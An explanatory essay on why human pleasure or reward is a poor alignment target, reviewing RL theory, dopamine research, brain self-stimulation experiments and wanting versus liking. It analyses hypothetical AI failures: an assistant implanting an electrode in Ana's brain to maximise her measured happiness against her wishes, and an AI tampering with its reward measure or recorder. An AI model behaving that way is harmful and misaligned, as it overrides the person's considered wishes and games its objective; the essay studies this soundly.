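# Why human pleasure and reward may be a poor target for AI

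## What it would mean to aim an AI at human reward

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence act in ways that benefit people. One approach is to have an AI learn what people value and then promote it. One possible meaning of "what people value" is the pleasure or reward that events produce in a human brain. This target is appealing because hardly anyone denies that pleasure is good, and because the brain's reward system evolved around food, company, safety and other things that people mostly need. However, electrodes, drugs and engineered stimuli can produce pleasure or reward when none of those things is present.

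Suppose Ana has an AI assistant with a single instruction, to make her as happy as possible. The assistant tracks her happiness by measuring her brain activity. It can find her better work, arrange for her to see more of her friends, or get her bad knee treated. It can also act directly on her brain with a drug or an implanted electrode. If the electrode pushes the measurement higher than work and friends ever did, it is the better plan by the only standard the assistant has. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, describes similar thought experiments, in which a powerful AI with a goal like "make humans happy" ends up pumping people full of heroin.

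### Reward in machines and in brains

The vocabulary for discussing Ana's case comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries actions and receives a number after each one. This number is the reward signal, and from it the program learns which situations and actions are worth repeating. The rule that fixes how much reward each event yields is the reward function. For a chess program it might be very short: 1 for a win, 0 for everything else. Nearly every move then earns nothing, so the program also needs a learned value for each position, which is an estimate of the future reward that the position leads to. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, the learned value estimates the sum

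r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on.

These estimates start out wrong, and the program corrects them step by step using a prediction error:

prediction error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the learned value of the situation the learner is leaving, r is the reward it receives on the way, and V(next) is the learned value of the situation it reaches. A positive error means things went better than expected, so the learner raises V(now). After a negative error it lowers V(now).

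In the symposium talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese, which carries a reward of 1. At first the sound has no value to the mouse, so V(now) is 0. Nothing rewarding follows the cheese, so V(next) is also 0, and the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. This error raises the value of the sound. Once that value reaches 1, the cheese produces no error, and a sound without cheese produces an error of −1. If a light then starts to come on before the sound, no cheese arrives with the light, but with γ at 0.9 the step from light to sound has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the light gains value too. On this account, money works the same way. A $20 note has value because of what tends to follow from having one, so the reward function doesn't need to include banknotes.

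Neuroscientists apply this model to animals and people chiefly because of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague published an analysis of recordings from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of macaques. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts that most of the neurons (55 to 80 per cent) fired more in response to an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. Their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to come. This is the pattern of errors in the mouse example. The timing matches too. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024), a delayed reward produces a dip in firing when it was due and a burst when it comes.

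There is also causal evidence. A rat that already knows that a tone predicts food will learn little about a visual cue added to the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. Steinberg and colleagues used light to switch on the dopamine neurons of rats in this situation, and the rats did learn about the added cue. Dudhabhate and Costa treat the result as a striking confirmation of the theory. The result also bears directly on Ana's case, because an artificial signal produced the learning that normally requires a real surprise.

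The evidence from people is thinner. Some of it comes from brain scans, and some from operations on patients with Parkinson's disease, during which researchers can record from single neurons. *A computational approach to "free will" constrained by the games we play* (2012) describes such recordings, which Zaghloul and colleagues made while patients did a gambling task. *Electrophysiological evidence for functionally distinct neuronal populations in the human substantia nigra* (2014) reports earlier findings that some neurons in the substantia nigra, a midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons, fire in bursts after unexpected rewards. The samples in these surgical studies are small, and the patients have a disease that destroys dopamine neurons.

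The model also does not easily explain some important findings. Dopamine release can ramp up as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects. The simple theory does not predict this, though a small change to the theory can account for it. The finding that dopamine supports learning even when there is no reward is harder to explain. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving toward a new theory that will either greatly improve the present framework or replace it. A designer who hoped to measure a person's reward from their dopamine would therefore be relying on an unsettled theory. The worry about Ana still applies, because it requires only that something in her brain functions as pleasure or reward and that the assistant can raise it directly.

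Researchers also disagree about what belongs in a human reward function. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, defines it as a person's innate disposition to treat stimuli as having values for the purpose of learning. Under this definition, food, sex and some social interactions have positive values, and injury and illness have negative ones. Ice cream, books, sports and particular friendships are not included, because people have to learn to value them. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, accepts a similar list of innate rewards and adds evidence that very young children seek company and novelty for their own sake. But he argues that learning can add to the list. In an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, rats learned that a cue predicted sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar with a chemical that made the rats sick. The rats kept pressing a lever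 to obtain the cue, even though they no longer wanted the sugar water. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself.

The disagreement is partly about words, but it would change what an AI pursues. Under Rigoli's definition, an AI aimed at Ana's reward function would have to count things she came to care about through experience or by imitating other people, whereas under Butlin's it could ignore them except as ways of triggering something innate. The worry about electrodes depends on Butlin's narrower definition.

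### What an AI might learn to promote

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that AI agents should learn what individual people value and base their objectives on it. Butlin gives the example of an AI built to serve the public good, which might learn what many people value and promote some aggregate of it. He finds grounds for both optimism and pessimism about reward as a target, and points out that this approach leaves open which human valuations the AI should learn. He distinguishes four kinds, which clearly differ in a smoker who would like to quit.

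| What the AI learns | What it consists of | In the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | What a person picks or tends to pick | He buys a packet most days |
| Desires and beliefs about what is good | Wants, intentions, and judgments that one thing is better than another | He wants to stop and thinks smoking is bad for him |
| Values computed below awareness | The learned values that his brain attaches to actions and outcomes | A cigarette after coffee has a high learned value |
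| Dispositions to feel pleasure or be rewarded | The responses from which his other values are learned | Nicotine triggers reward whatever he thinks of it |

Suppose a smoker wants to quit. An AI that promotes his choices would keep giving him cigarettes, while one that promotes his considered desires might hide them. An AI that promotes his reward would have no reason to stop at cigarettes if a purer source of the same effect were available.

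Russell's proposal belongs in the top row, since Butlin reads him as treating preferences as dispositions to choose. The worry about human reward is therefore an objection to one version of the proposal, in which the AI is aimed at that reward, and not to the proposal as Russell framed it.

The usual method of learning from behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning, would not deliver a reward function in Butlin's sense either. In this method, an AI watches what a person does and infers a reward function that would explain it. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that this recovers the person's preferences, meaning the total value they place on an outcome, but not the reward function that helped to generate those preferences. For example, if Miriam gets a flu vaccination, an AI might infer that being vaccinated is rewarding for her, when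 she only puts up with the needle to avoid the flu. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person values. If flu counts as −10 for Miriam, and vaccination cuts her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, then vaccination is worth 1.5 to her even though its intrinsic value is zero.

The word "reward" hides this difference. In AI research, a reward function is often just a formal way to specify whatever the system should pursue. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that it could encode a person's instructions, informed preferences or well-being, among other targets, so an AI paper that proposes to learn "human reward" may not be about brains at all.

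One reason to aim an AI at reward itself, rather than at preferences, is that preferences are an awkward target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists difficulties that Russell and others concede: people's preferences change, some are antisocial, and they are hard to combine across people and to infer from behaviour. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, adds that a preference alone doesn't show the reasons behind it. He cites a test in which children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and receive the tray that they do *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five even though they understand the rule. An AI that learned only from their pointing would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala proposes instead to identify human values with the brain's learned values, which are carried by the good or bad feelings attached to concepts.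 A person's reward function arguably goes deeper than these learned values because, according to Butlin, it describes their most fundamental values, from which they learned the others.

This claim to be fundamental rests on a step that de Font-Reaulx disputes in his talk. In a standard program, the same number corrects the learner's estimates and defines what the learner is trying to maximise. De Font-Reaulx thinks these two functions are separate in people. On his view, a reward signal is evidence about how good something is for the person's purposes, much as a signal from the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. A manufactured reward signal would then resemble an optical illusion, which a person should discount once they know its source. If he is right, an AI that maximises Ana's reward signal is maximising evidence that things are good for her purposes, regardless of whether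 they are. But this is a recent philosophical proposal, and the four-premise argument below does not rely on it.

### The argument in four premises

The reasoning behind Ana's case can be set out as follows.

1. The AI's objective is to raise some measure of human pleasure, drive satisfaction or reward. (Drives are states such as hunger and thirst, which eating and drinking relieve.)
2. Means other than the events that it evolved to track can push this measure very high.
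3. A capable optimiser will choose such means when they are cheaper.
4. The resulting life is bad for the person who lives it.

The conclusion is that the measure is a poor target for alignment.

Premise 1 is a supposition about design, and readers may doubt that anyone would build such an AI, but researchers have discussed a related idea. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes and criticises a passage in which David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, say they expect agents connected to the world to find "no shortage of grounded signals" from which to construct their rewards. These signals could include measurements of people's bodies and moods, though planning to learn from such measurements is quite different from planning to maximise anyone's pleasure.

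Whether premise 2 is true depends on how brains work and on which measure the designer picks. An electrode might raise one measure a lot and barely raise another. For the argument to work, the electrode or the drug must also produce more than a brief thrill, because the assistant is comparing whole courses of action, and a year of friendship may add up to more than an afternoon of stimulation.

Premise 3 depends heavily on the words "when they are cheaper". "Cheaper" here takes into account everything that stands in the way of a plan, including Ana's refusal, the law and the difficulty of brain surgery. For an assistant that can do little more than send messages and book appointments, the easiest way to make Ana happier may be to arrange for her to see her friends. The premise becomes more plausible as the assistant's abilities grow.

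Premise 4 is an ethical claim, so experiments alone can't settle it. Most people who hear Ana's case think something has gone badly wrong for her. But a strict hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes, can accept the first three premises and reply that the electrode greatly benefited her, provided it really produces pleasure. AISafety.info concedes in a footnote that some people hold this view.

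The argument holds even if the assistant understands Ana. It may correctly predict that the plan would horrify her, but her horror affects its objective only by changing the reading, and the electrode can offset that change.

### Wireheading a person and wireheading an AI

The word "wireheading" comes from the science fiction of Larry Niven. In his 1969 novella, addicts run current into the brain's pleasure centre through an implant, an idea drawn from 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to receive electrical brain stimulation. The word now also refers to an AI manipulating its own reward signal.

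Tomasik (2014) illustrates the second meaning with an agent that can rewrite the part of its own code that reports reward. If its goal is a high reported reward, the surest plan is to change the code so that it always reports the maximum. An agent with goals about the outside world would judge this change by its current goals, foresee that it would stop pursuing them, and leave the code alone. Tomasik therefore suspects that sophisticated AIs would mostly not wirehead themselves, though he calls the argument speculative.

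His reason for optimism does not carry over to people. Ana's brain is part of the outside world, and the assistant's goal is to increase her happiness. An assistant that would never touch its own code could still implant the electrode, because doing so would serve its goal as written. If it instead hacked the device that records her brain activity, so that the display showed perfect bliss while Ana felt the same as before, it would be tampering with its own measure, like Tomasik's self-rewriting agent. Better security around the code and the recorder might prevent that tampering, but it would not stop the assistant from implanting the electrode, because in that case the recorder is working correctly. The argument against human reward as a target concerns only cases like the electrode, in which the AI really does raise the reward in a person's brain.

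## Electrical stimulation of reward circuits in animals and people

Since the 1950s, researchers have implanted electrodes like the one in Ana's case in the brains of rats, mice and a small number of people, and let the subjects switch on the current themselves. This work supplies most of the behavioural evidence for premise 2, that artificial means can push a measure of reward very high. The measure is usually how often an animal presses a lever for the current. Some experiments also test what the animal will give up, or put up with, to keep pressing.

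### Olds and Milner's rats

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the rewarding effect of brain stimulation by accident at McGill University in Montreal. They had meant to study the brain systems that control sleep, according to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of student revision notes. Olds put a rat with an implanted electrode in an open enclosure and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Olds (2024), he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. He gave more bursts there and none elsewhere, and went home convinced that he had made a real discovery.

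A rat might linger in one corner for many reasons, so a better test was to let it control the current. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits Milner with building the box and lever that made this possible. Each press sent a brief pulse to the electrode and did nothing else. If the pulse made the rat press more often, the pulse was a reinforcer, which psychologists define as an event that makes an animal repeat the action that led to it, regardless of what the animal feels.

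In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), Olds and Milner tested fifteen rats that could press a lever to stimulate their own brains through electrodes. They alternated periods with the current on and off, because a restless rat will sometimes press a lever for no reason. The strongest results came from the septal area, near the middle of the front part of the brain. Rats with electrodes there spent between 75 and 92 per cent of the time pressing when the current was on, and far less when it was off. One of them pressed more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that these rates were comparable to those produced by natural rewards, which is why Olds and Milner inferred that the stimulation was itself rewarding.

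The effect of stimulation depended heavily on the electrode's location. In an early mapping experiment that Olds later described, 76 electrodes sampled points across the midbrain and forebrain of rats. The rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 of these points, avoided the current at 11, and showed no motivational effect at the other 29. Someone placing electrodes almost at random in these regions would therefore have hit a reward site nearly half the time.

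Rats with well-placed electrodes could keep pressing the lever for a very long time. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook figure based on a 1956 article by Olds, reports that some of his rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, at up to 5,000 presses an hour. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, left the current available to one rat for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute over the whole period, or about 840,000 presses. The experimenters ended the test, and their daily records showed no sign that the rat was about to stop.

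This was a single rat, so it shows that such behavior is possible but not how common it is. Retellings of this research tend to omit that the rat must have stopped pressing at least to drink, since it couldn't have lived for 20 days without water.

### The rats that starved

*Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965) is the most likely source of the popular story that rats will press a lever for pleasure until they die. The experiment was real, but its details change what readers should conclude from it.

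The hungry rats had a limited time each day to press a bar for food, and pressing for brain stimulation instead used up that time. All the rats with electrodes in the septal area, the region that had produced Olds and Milner's best results, ate enough to maintain their weight. Another ten had electrodes aimed at the hypothalamus and the medial forebrain bundle, a thick tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus and connects the midbrain to the front of the brain. Four of these also maintained their weight. The other six, whose electrodes sat extensively in the fibre bundle, spent most of each session stimulating themselves, all but ignored the food, and starved.

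Self-starvation happened in a minority of the rats, at one electrode site, under a schedule that forced them to choose between food and current. Olds's best site produced no cases. A rat with an electrode in a "pleasure centre" therefore won't necessarily starve itself.

The experiment is still alarming. The schedule gave each rat enough time to eat, as the survivors showed, and hunger is about as strong a competing motive as an experimenter can arrange. Yet it wasn't strong enough for the six rats. The variation between sites is reassuring about accidents, but much less so about an AI optimiser, which would have no reason to pick an average site and could search for the one with the strongest effect.

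### Switching on dopamine neurons with light

An electrode's current activates every type of cell near the tip, along with any nerve fibres passing through, so the early experiments could not show which neurons were responsible. Optogenetics largely solves this problem. Researchers use a virus to give one type of neuron a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then make those neurons fire by shining a laser through an implanted optical fibre.

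Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, used this method on eight mice. The mice were not hungry, had never learned to press a lever, and received no food for doing so. Pressing the active lever triggered five seconds of stimulation, while a second lever did nothing. The mice quickly learned to press the active lever and switched when the researchers swapped the two. Four control mice, which had the surgery and the laser but not the light-sensitive protein, did not learn. This shows, more clearly than the original rat experiments could, that activity in dopamine neurons is enough to teach an animal a new action.

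The researchers also looked for satiation. An animal working for food slows down as it fills up, but these mice pressed as much in the second of two one-hour sessions as in the first, with a break of about five minutes between them. The test covered only eight mice and two hours, but the finding fits Valenstein and Beer's rat. It matters for the argument about AI because appetite normally limits how much reward a meal can give, and the stimulation seems to have bypassed that limit.

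However, animals may limit their effort for a reward even when it does not satiate them. When Rossi and colleagues raised the number of presses required for each stimulation from one to three and then to five, the mice pressed just enough more to keep the number of stimulations about the same. They appeared to be holding their intake steady rather than maximizing it. When the requirement instead rose by five presses after every stimulation, they soon cut back. They also stopped almost at once when the laser no longer worked, faster than animals typically give up on a lever that used to deliver food. Four mice that received stimulation every ten seconds as long as they left the lever alone learned to press less. The mice tracked what their actions earned and adjusted to it, which does not look like a mindless reflex.

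Experiments on a different set of neurons produced similar results, with a complication. Cole, Robinson and Berridge (2018), in *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens*, studied a region in the front of the brain that receives dopamine. They targeted neurons with D1 dopamine receptors in one group of mice and neurons with D2 receptors in another. A mouse could touch a metal spout to turn on a laser that stimulated these neurons for one second. Mice with light-sensitive D1 neurons touched the spout more than 500 times in an average half-hour session, and some touched it thousands of times, while control mice averaged around ten touches. The researchers moved the working spout twice over nine days to test whether the mice were seeking the laser or touching the same spout out of habit.

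The D2 mice touched the spout less often, dozens to hundreds of times a session. In a second test, where a mouse could earn the laser by moving around in a particular corner, they showed no preference for the corner, and a few gradually began to avoid it. The same stimulation of the same cells looked mildly rewarding in one test and neutral or slightly unpleasant in the other. A designer who used a single behavioural test to measure reward could have reached either conclusion about the D2 mice, depending on the test.

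### Animals that persist through foot shock

Pressing a lever takes a mouse little effort, so researchers have added punishment to test whether an animal will accept real harm. Vincent Pascoli and colleagues in Geneva let mice stimulate their own dopamine neurons, then gave them electric shocks for doing so. Only a fraction of the mice kept stimulating themselves.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, used a similar design. Their mice poked their noses into a hole to earn three seconds of laser stimulation of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain. The mice trained in eleven daily sessions. Then, for three days, every third stimulation came with a half-second shock to the feet. Some mice soon cut back, while others kept seeking the stimulation despite the shocks.

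The proportions varied between batches of mice.

| Batch in Yang and colleagues' experiments | Persisted through shock | Cut back |
|---|---|---|
| First behavioural experiment | 19 | 19 |
| Control group in the second experiment | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Test group in the second experiment, before treatment | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Test group in the third experiment, before treatment | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

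Between 30 and 50 per cent of the mice persisted. A clustering program divided the animals into two groups by their behaviour on the last two days of punishment, and a stronger shock or a different way of dividing them might well have produced different numbers.

Yang and colleagues found that the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps animals detect and respond to threats, reacted less to the shock in the mice that persisted than in the others. The persistent mice did not seem to feel less pain, since they reacted to a hot plate about as fast as the others. They also did not work harder for the laser when it took more and more effort to earn, although they had taken more stimulation during training. When the researchers used a drug to quieten the superior colliculus in the test group of their second experiment, the number of mice that persisted rose from 6 of 20 to 16 of 20. Boosting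 the region's activity in the third experiment cut the number from 12 of 24 to 7 of 24.

This evidence suggests that mice that value the stimulation about equally can differ in how well harm restrains them. An animal may keep pressing through pain because harm does little to restrain it, so its persistence is a poor guide to how rewarding the stimulation is.

In all of the optogenetic experiments described here, the mice had no other reward to work for. Each chamber held only a working lever, hole, spout or corner and some that did nothing. This limits how well the results apply to Ana's assistant, which would have other plans to weigh against the electrode. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats did have another reward available, and most of them chose it.

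### Robert Heath's patients

The psychiatrist Robert Heath, at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients in the 1950s. His work produced the most famous human cases, but it is a poor basis for strong conclusions, both scientifically and ethically.

*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (Heath, 1963) described two patients who could stimulate several points in their own brains. José Delgado's book *Physical Control of the Mind* appears to describe the same two cases. One patient had narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep without warning. He carried a portable stimulator for 17 weeks, and a counter recorded how often he pressed each button. His favourite button stimulated the septal area. He said that it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one and often became impatient and anxious.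 Pressing the button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, which gave him a practical reason to use it.

The second patient, who had epilepsy, also enjoyed septal stimulation, but he most often stimulated a point in the thalamus, even though this left him irritable. He explained that the current there brought him close to recovering a memory he couldn't quite grasp, and he kept pressing to try to reach it. His press counts alone would have been a misleading measure of what he enjoyed. Heath concluded that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

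Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old man identified in the papers as B-19. He had temporal lobe epilepsy and had been hospitalized repeatedly for chronic suicidal depression. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) reported that stimulating his septal area produced pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation. When he controlled the current himself, he reached what the paper called "an almost overwhelming euphoria and elation", and the researchers had to disconnect him despite his vigorous protests.

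Some retellings give his rate as 1,500 presses an hour and others as 1,500 a session. Heath's second paper on the case, "Pleasure and Brain Activity in Man", shows that 1,500 was the count for one session. B-19 had the device for three hours at a time, and on three occasions he pressed it 1,200, 1,500 and 900 times. The highest count works out at 500 presses an hour, or about one every seven seconds. Valenstein and Beer's rat pressed more than three times as fast and kept going for weeks.

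The experiment was meant to make a gay man heterosexual. Moan and Heath used the euphoria to try to train him to respond to women, and Heath arranged for a prostitute to have sex with him in the laboratory while equipment recorded his brain activity. This was abuse. Homosexuality is not an illness, although American psychiatry still classed it as one in 1972, and a suicidal patient could not freely refuse an experiment run by the people caring for him. He was not the only vulnerable person Heath used. *The Orgasmic Brain*, an online account of Heath's work, mentions a young man with a mild intellectual disability, known as the most violent patient in the state, whom Heath treated in 1976.

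The evidence is also hard to check. Heath filmed his patients during stimulation, but Tulane did not let a journalist see the films when he asked in 2005, as he recounts in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*. The claims about B-19 therefore rest mainly on reports by researchers who wanted the treatment to work and knew when the current was on. The patient also knew what they hoped to see. The count of presses is less open to wishful interpretation than the descriptions of his mood, but it comes from three sessions with one man.

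In an interview quoted in *The Orgasmic Brain*, Heath claimed that stimulating patients' pleasure systems stopped rage attacks in people with psychosis and turned off the pain of cancer and arthritis. If true, these claims make it harder to apply his results to somebody like Ana. A person in constant pain or despair gets relief from the current as well as any pleasure, and may press the button for the relief.

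### Pain treatment and deep brain stimulation

A case from 1986 comes much closer to the popular image. In *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation*, Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with chronic pain whose doctors had placed an electrode in her thalamus and given her control of the stimulator. She found that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she used the device all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged her family to keep it from her, then demanded it back after a short break.

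This may be the most important human case for the argument about AI, because the stimulation took precedence over an ordinary life. B-19 was in a laboratory with a button and little else to do, whereas this woman was at home with people who depended on her. Her requests to her family also recall the smoker who wants to quit, because her use of the dial conflicted with at least some of her considered wishes. Still, she was one patient, and doctors published her case because it was unusual. Nobody can estimate from it how often this would happen without knowing how many people had similar implants and used them sensibly.

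Modern patients seldom have this kind of control. In deep brain stimulation, implanted electrodes deliver continuous pulses, and clinicians adjust the strength from outside the body. Doctors first used it for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease and have since tried it on psychiatric conditions that resist other treatment. For *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2015), De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 patients in Amsterdam with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, the region that Cole and colleagues stimulated in mice. Their obsessions and compulsions had been so severe that some patients had considered suicide.

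Seven of the 18 patients had had short periods of hypomania, a state of unusually high energy and spirits, after clinicians changed their stimulation settings. It usually followed an increase in voltage and lasted about two days. Most of them enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, although two also found it a bit too much. This is recent evidence from several people that current in a reward region can produce a state they want to prolong. But wishing a good mood would last is much less extreme than neglecting a family to prolong it. And because the patients couldn't turn up the current themselves, we can't tell from the interviews how many would have done so.

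Over the longer term, continuous stimulation in a reward region on the whole made these patients more engaged with their lives, rather than absorbed in private pleasure. Fourteen of them told de Haan and colleagues that they had become more interested in the world around them, and thirteen said that they dared to make plans and do things again. One man arranged to go to university, twenty years after his illness had prevented it. Another patient cleaned her whole house in a day, a job that she would normally have been too frightened to do. However, some patients became irritable or lost old friends, and one woman regretted that she cared less about other people than she used to.

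This doesn't refute the worry about Ana, because the clinicians chose the settings to treat an illness, whereas her assistant would choose them to maximise a reading. But it does show that an electrode in a reward region need not have one fixed effect on how a person lives, and that who chooses the settings, and why, can matter as much as the current. The study had no control group, so some of the changes may have come from general recovery and therapy rather than the current. The researchers deliberately chose patients with varied experiences, so the study can show which effects are possible but not how common each one is.

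No experiment has tested how a healthy adult with work, friends and free access to a stimulator would behave over months or years, which is the question that matters most for Ana. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve one. The people who have had electrodes in these regions were nearly all ill, often desperately, and only a handful controlled the current themselves. One could reasonably think that most healthy people would behave like Rossi's mice, taking a steady amount and stopping when it took more to get it, or that almost anyone would behave like the woman with the thalamic implant, given the right site and enough current. The human evidence is too thin to choose between these views.

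### What a count of presses can establish

The animal evidence is much stronger, at least about behaviour. Researchers have repeatedly shown in rats and mice, using both electricity and light, that direct stimulation can teach an animal an action and keep it working without any natural reward. At some sites and under some schedules, a starving rat can choose stimulation over food. If an AI measured reward by how hard a creature will work for something, premise 2 would be well supported for rats and mice, and plausible for people.

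The mice in Rossi and colleagues' study worked for the stimulation, but their behaviour does not show whether they enjoyed it. In another test, the laser stayed on for as long as a mouse held down the lever. The researchers reasoned that if the stimulation felt good from moment to moment, the four mice in this test would learn to hold the lever down. Instead, their presses became shorter with training, while the number of presses stayed the same. The researchers could not rule out pleasure that came later, or that came from the change when the laser switched off.

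## Wanting, liking and which of them an AI would maximise

Rossi's mice kept pressing a lever for stimulation that they may not have enjoyed. The psychologist Kent Berridge thinks this can happen because one brain system makes an animal pursue a reward and another produces the pleasure of receiving it. The two usually work together, so people rarely notice the difference. But an AI that maximised someone's reward might make them crave things more without making them enjoy anything more.

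### How researchers measure wanting and liking

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) uses "liking", in quotation marks, for a pleasure reaction that an observer can detect, whether or not anyone reports a feeling. Newborn babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and rats make similar faces. To measure "liking" in a rat, researchers run a fine tube into its mouth, drip in sugar water and film its reactions. In the experiment described in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, each rat received one millilitre over a minute, and the signs of "liking" were tongue movements and paw licks. The rat doesn't have to approach the sugar or choose to drink it, so even an animal with no motivation can show whether it likes the taste.

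"Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull of a reward or its cue. Researchers measure it by how hard an animal works for a reward, or by whether it will work just to see or hear the cue. "Wanting" tends to come in surges. When researchers raised dopamine in a rat's brain for an hour, the rat's effort jumped each time a cue for the reward appeared, then fell back within about a minute after the cue disappeared.

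A considered desire is what a person wants in light of what they remember, expect and think is good. Berridge calls a similar state cognitive wanting and links it less closely to dopamine. The smoker who hopes to quit has a considered desire to stop, even while the sight of a lighter makes him "want" a cigarette.

The usual way to find out about someone's desires and pleasures is to ask. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015) describes questionnaires that cover wanting and liking separately. One, for Parkinson's patients with compulsions such as gambling, includes questions about how much they want a favourite food just before a meal and whether they enjoy gambling more than eating. Such questions can only pick up what people notice about themselves, and the paper warns that people are not always good at noticing.

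### Rats with almost no dopamine

Like most neuroscientists in the 1980s, Berridge believed that dopamine caused pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) recounts the series of experiments that changed his mind. The researchers used a poison to destroy 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum, two regions that normally receive a lot of it. Afterwards the rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still showed the normal "liking" reactions when sugar water ran into their mouths.

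The licking seems to have reflected pleasure and not just a reflex, because the rats could still learn to dislike the sweet taste, and then they gaped and shook their heads at it. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine also increased their "liking" of another sweet taste. Conversely, an electrode that promoted dopamine release made rats eat eagerly, but they showed no more "liking" for the food.

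Studies of people also suggest that pleasure does not depend on dopamine. Parkinson's patients, whose brains are short of dopamine, gave normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they were apathetic about such treats. According to Berridge, healthy people who took L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine, did not rate their feelings as any more pleasant.

The rat evidence is mixed, though. When rats drink freely from a spout, dopamine-blocking drugs shorten their bursts of licking, just as diluting the sugar does. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy*, a review, treats this as an apparent inconsistency because it suggests that the drugs do reduce pleasure. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* argues that a rat at a spout has to keep choosing to drink, so its licking depends on motivation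 as well as pleasure. This is a reasonable answer, but the conclusion drawn from rats then depends on facial reactions being a better guide than licking to what a rat enjoys. The human ratings are valuable because they don't depend on that assumption.

### Wanting a placebo, a disgusting taste and a shock

People can also pursue a drug when they report no pleasure from it. Robinson and Berridge describe a laboratory study in which cocaine users pressed one of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other a very low dose of cocaine. The users reported no feelings from the dose, and it had no measurable effect on their hearts. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, yet they repeatedly pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they took to be a placebo, but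 not for an actual placebo. A pleasure too faint to mention is hard to rule out. Even so, an observer would have reached opposite conclusions about what the cocaine was worth to the users depending on whether they relied on the users' choices or their words.

Berridge also describes an experiment in which rats learned that when a lever appeared through the wall, they would get a mouthful of water three times saltier than the ocean. They found the taste disgusting and shrank from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that depleted their sodium for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it, even though they had not tasted the salt again. Their "wanting" had overridden what they had learned about the taste. But the experiment does not show "wanting" without "liking", because, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains,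 a shortage of sodium makes rats enjoy salt as well as seek it.

*The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020) describes a better test of whether an animal can "want" something it doesn't like at all. The researchers put rats in a chamber with a metal rod that gave an electric shock when touched. Whenever a rat in the experimental group came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser stimulated neurons in its central amygdala, a region that helps to mark things as rewarding or threatening. Control rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could. The stimulated rats touched it five times on average on the first day and eight times on the third. They flinched at each shock as the control rats did, but soon came back to hover over the rod, and many chewed it. They climbed over a barrier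 to reach it, and later worked to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks.

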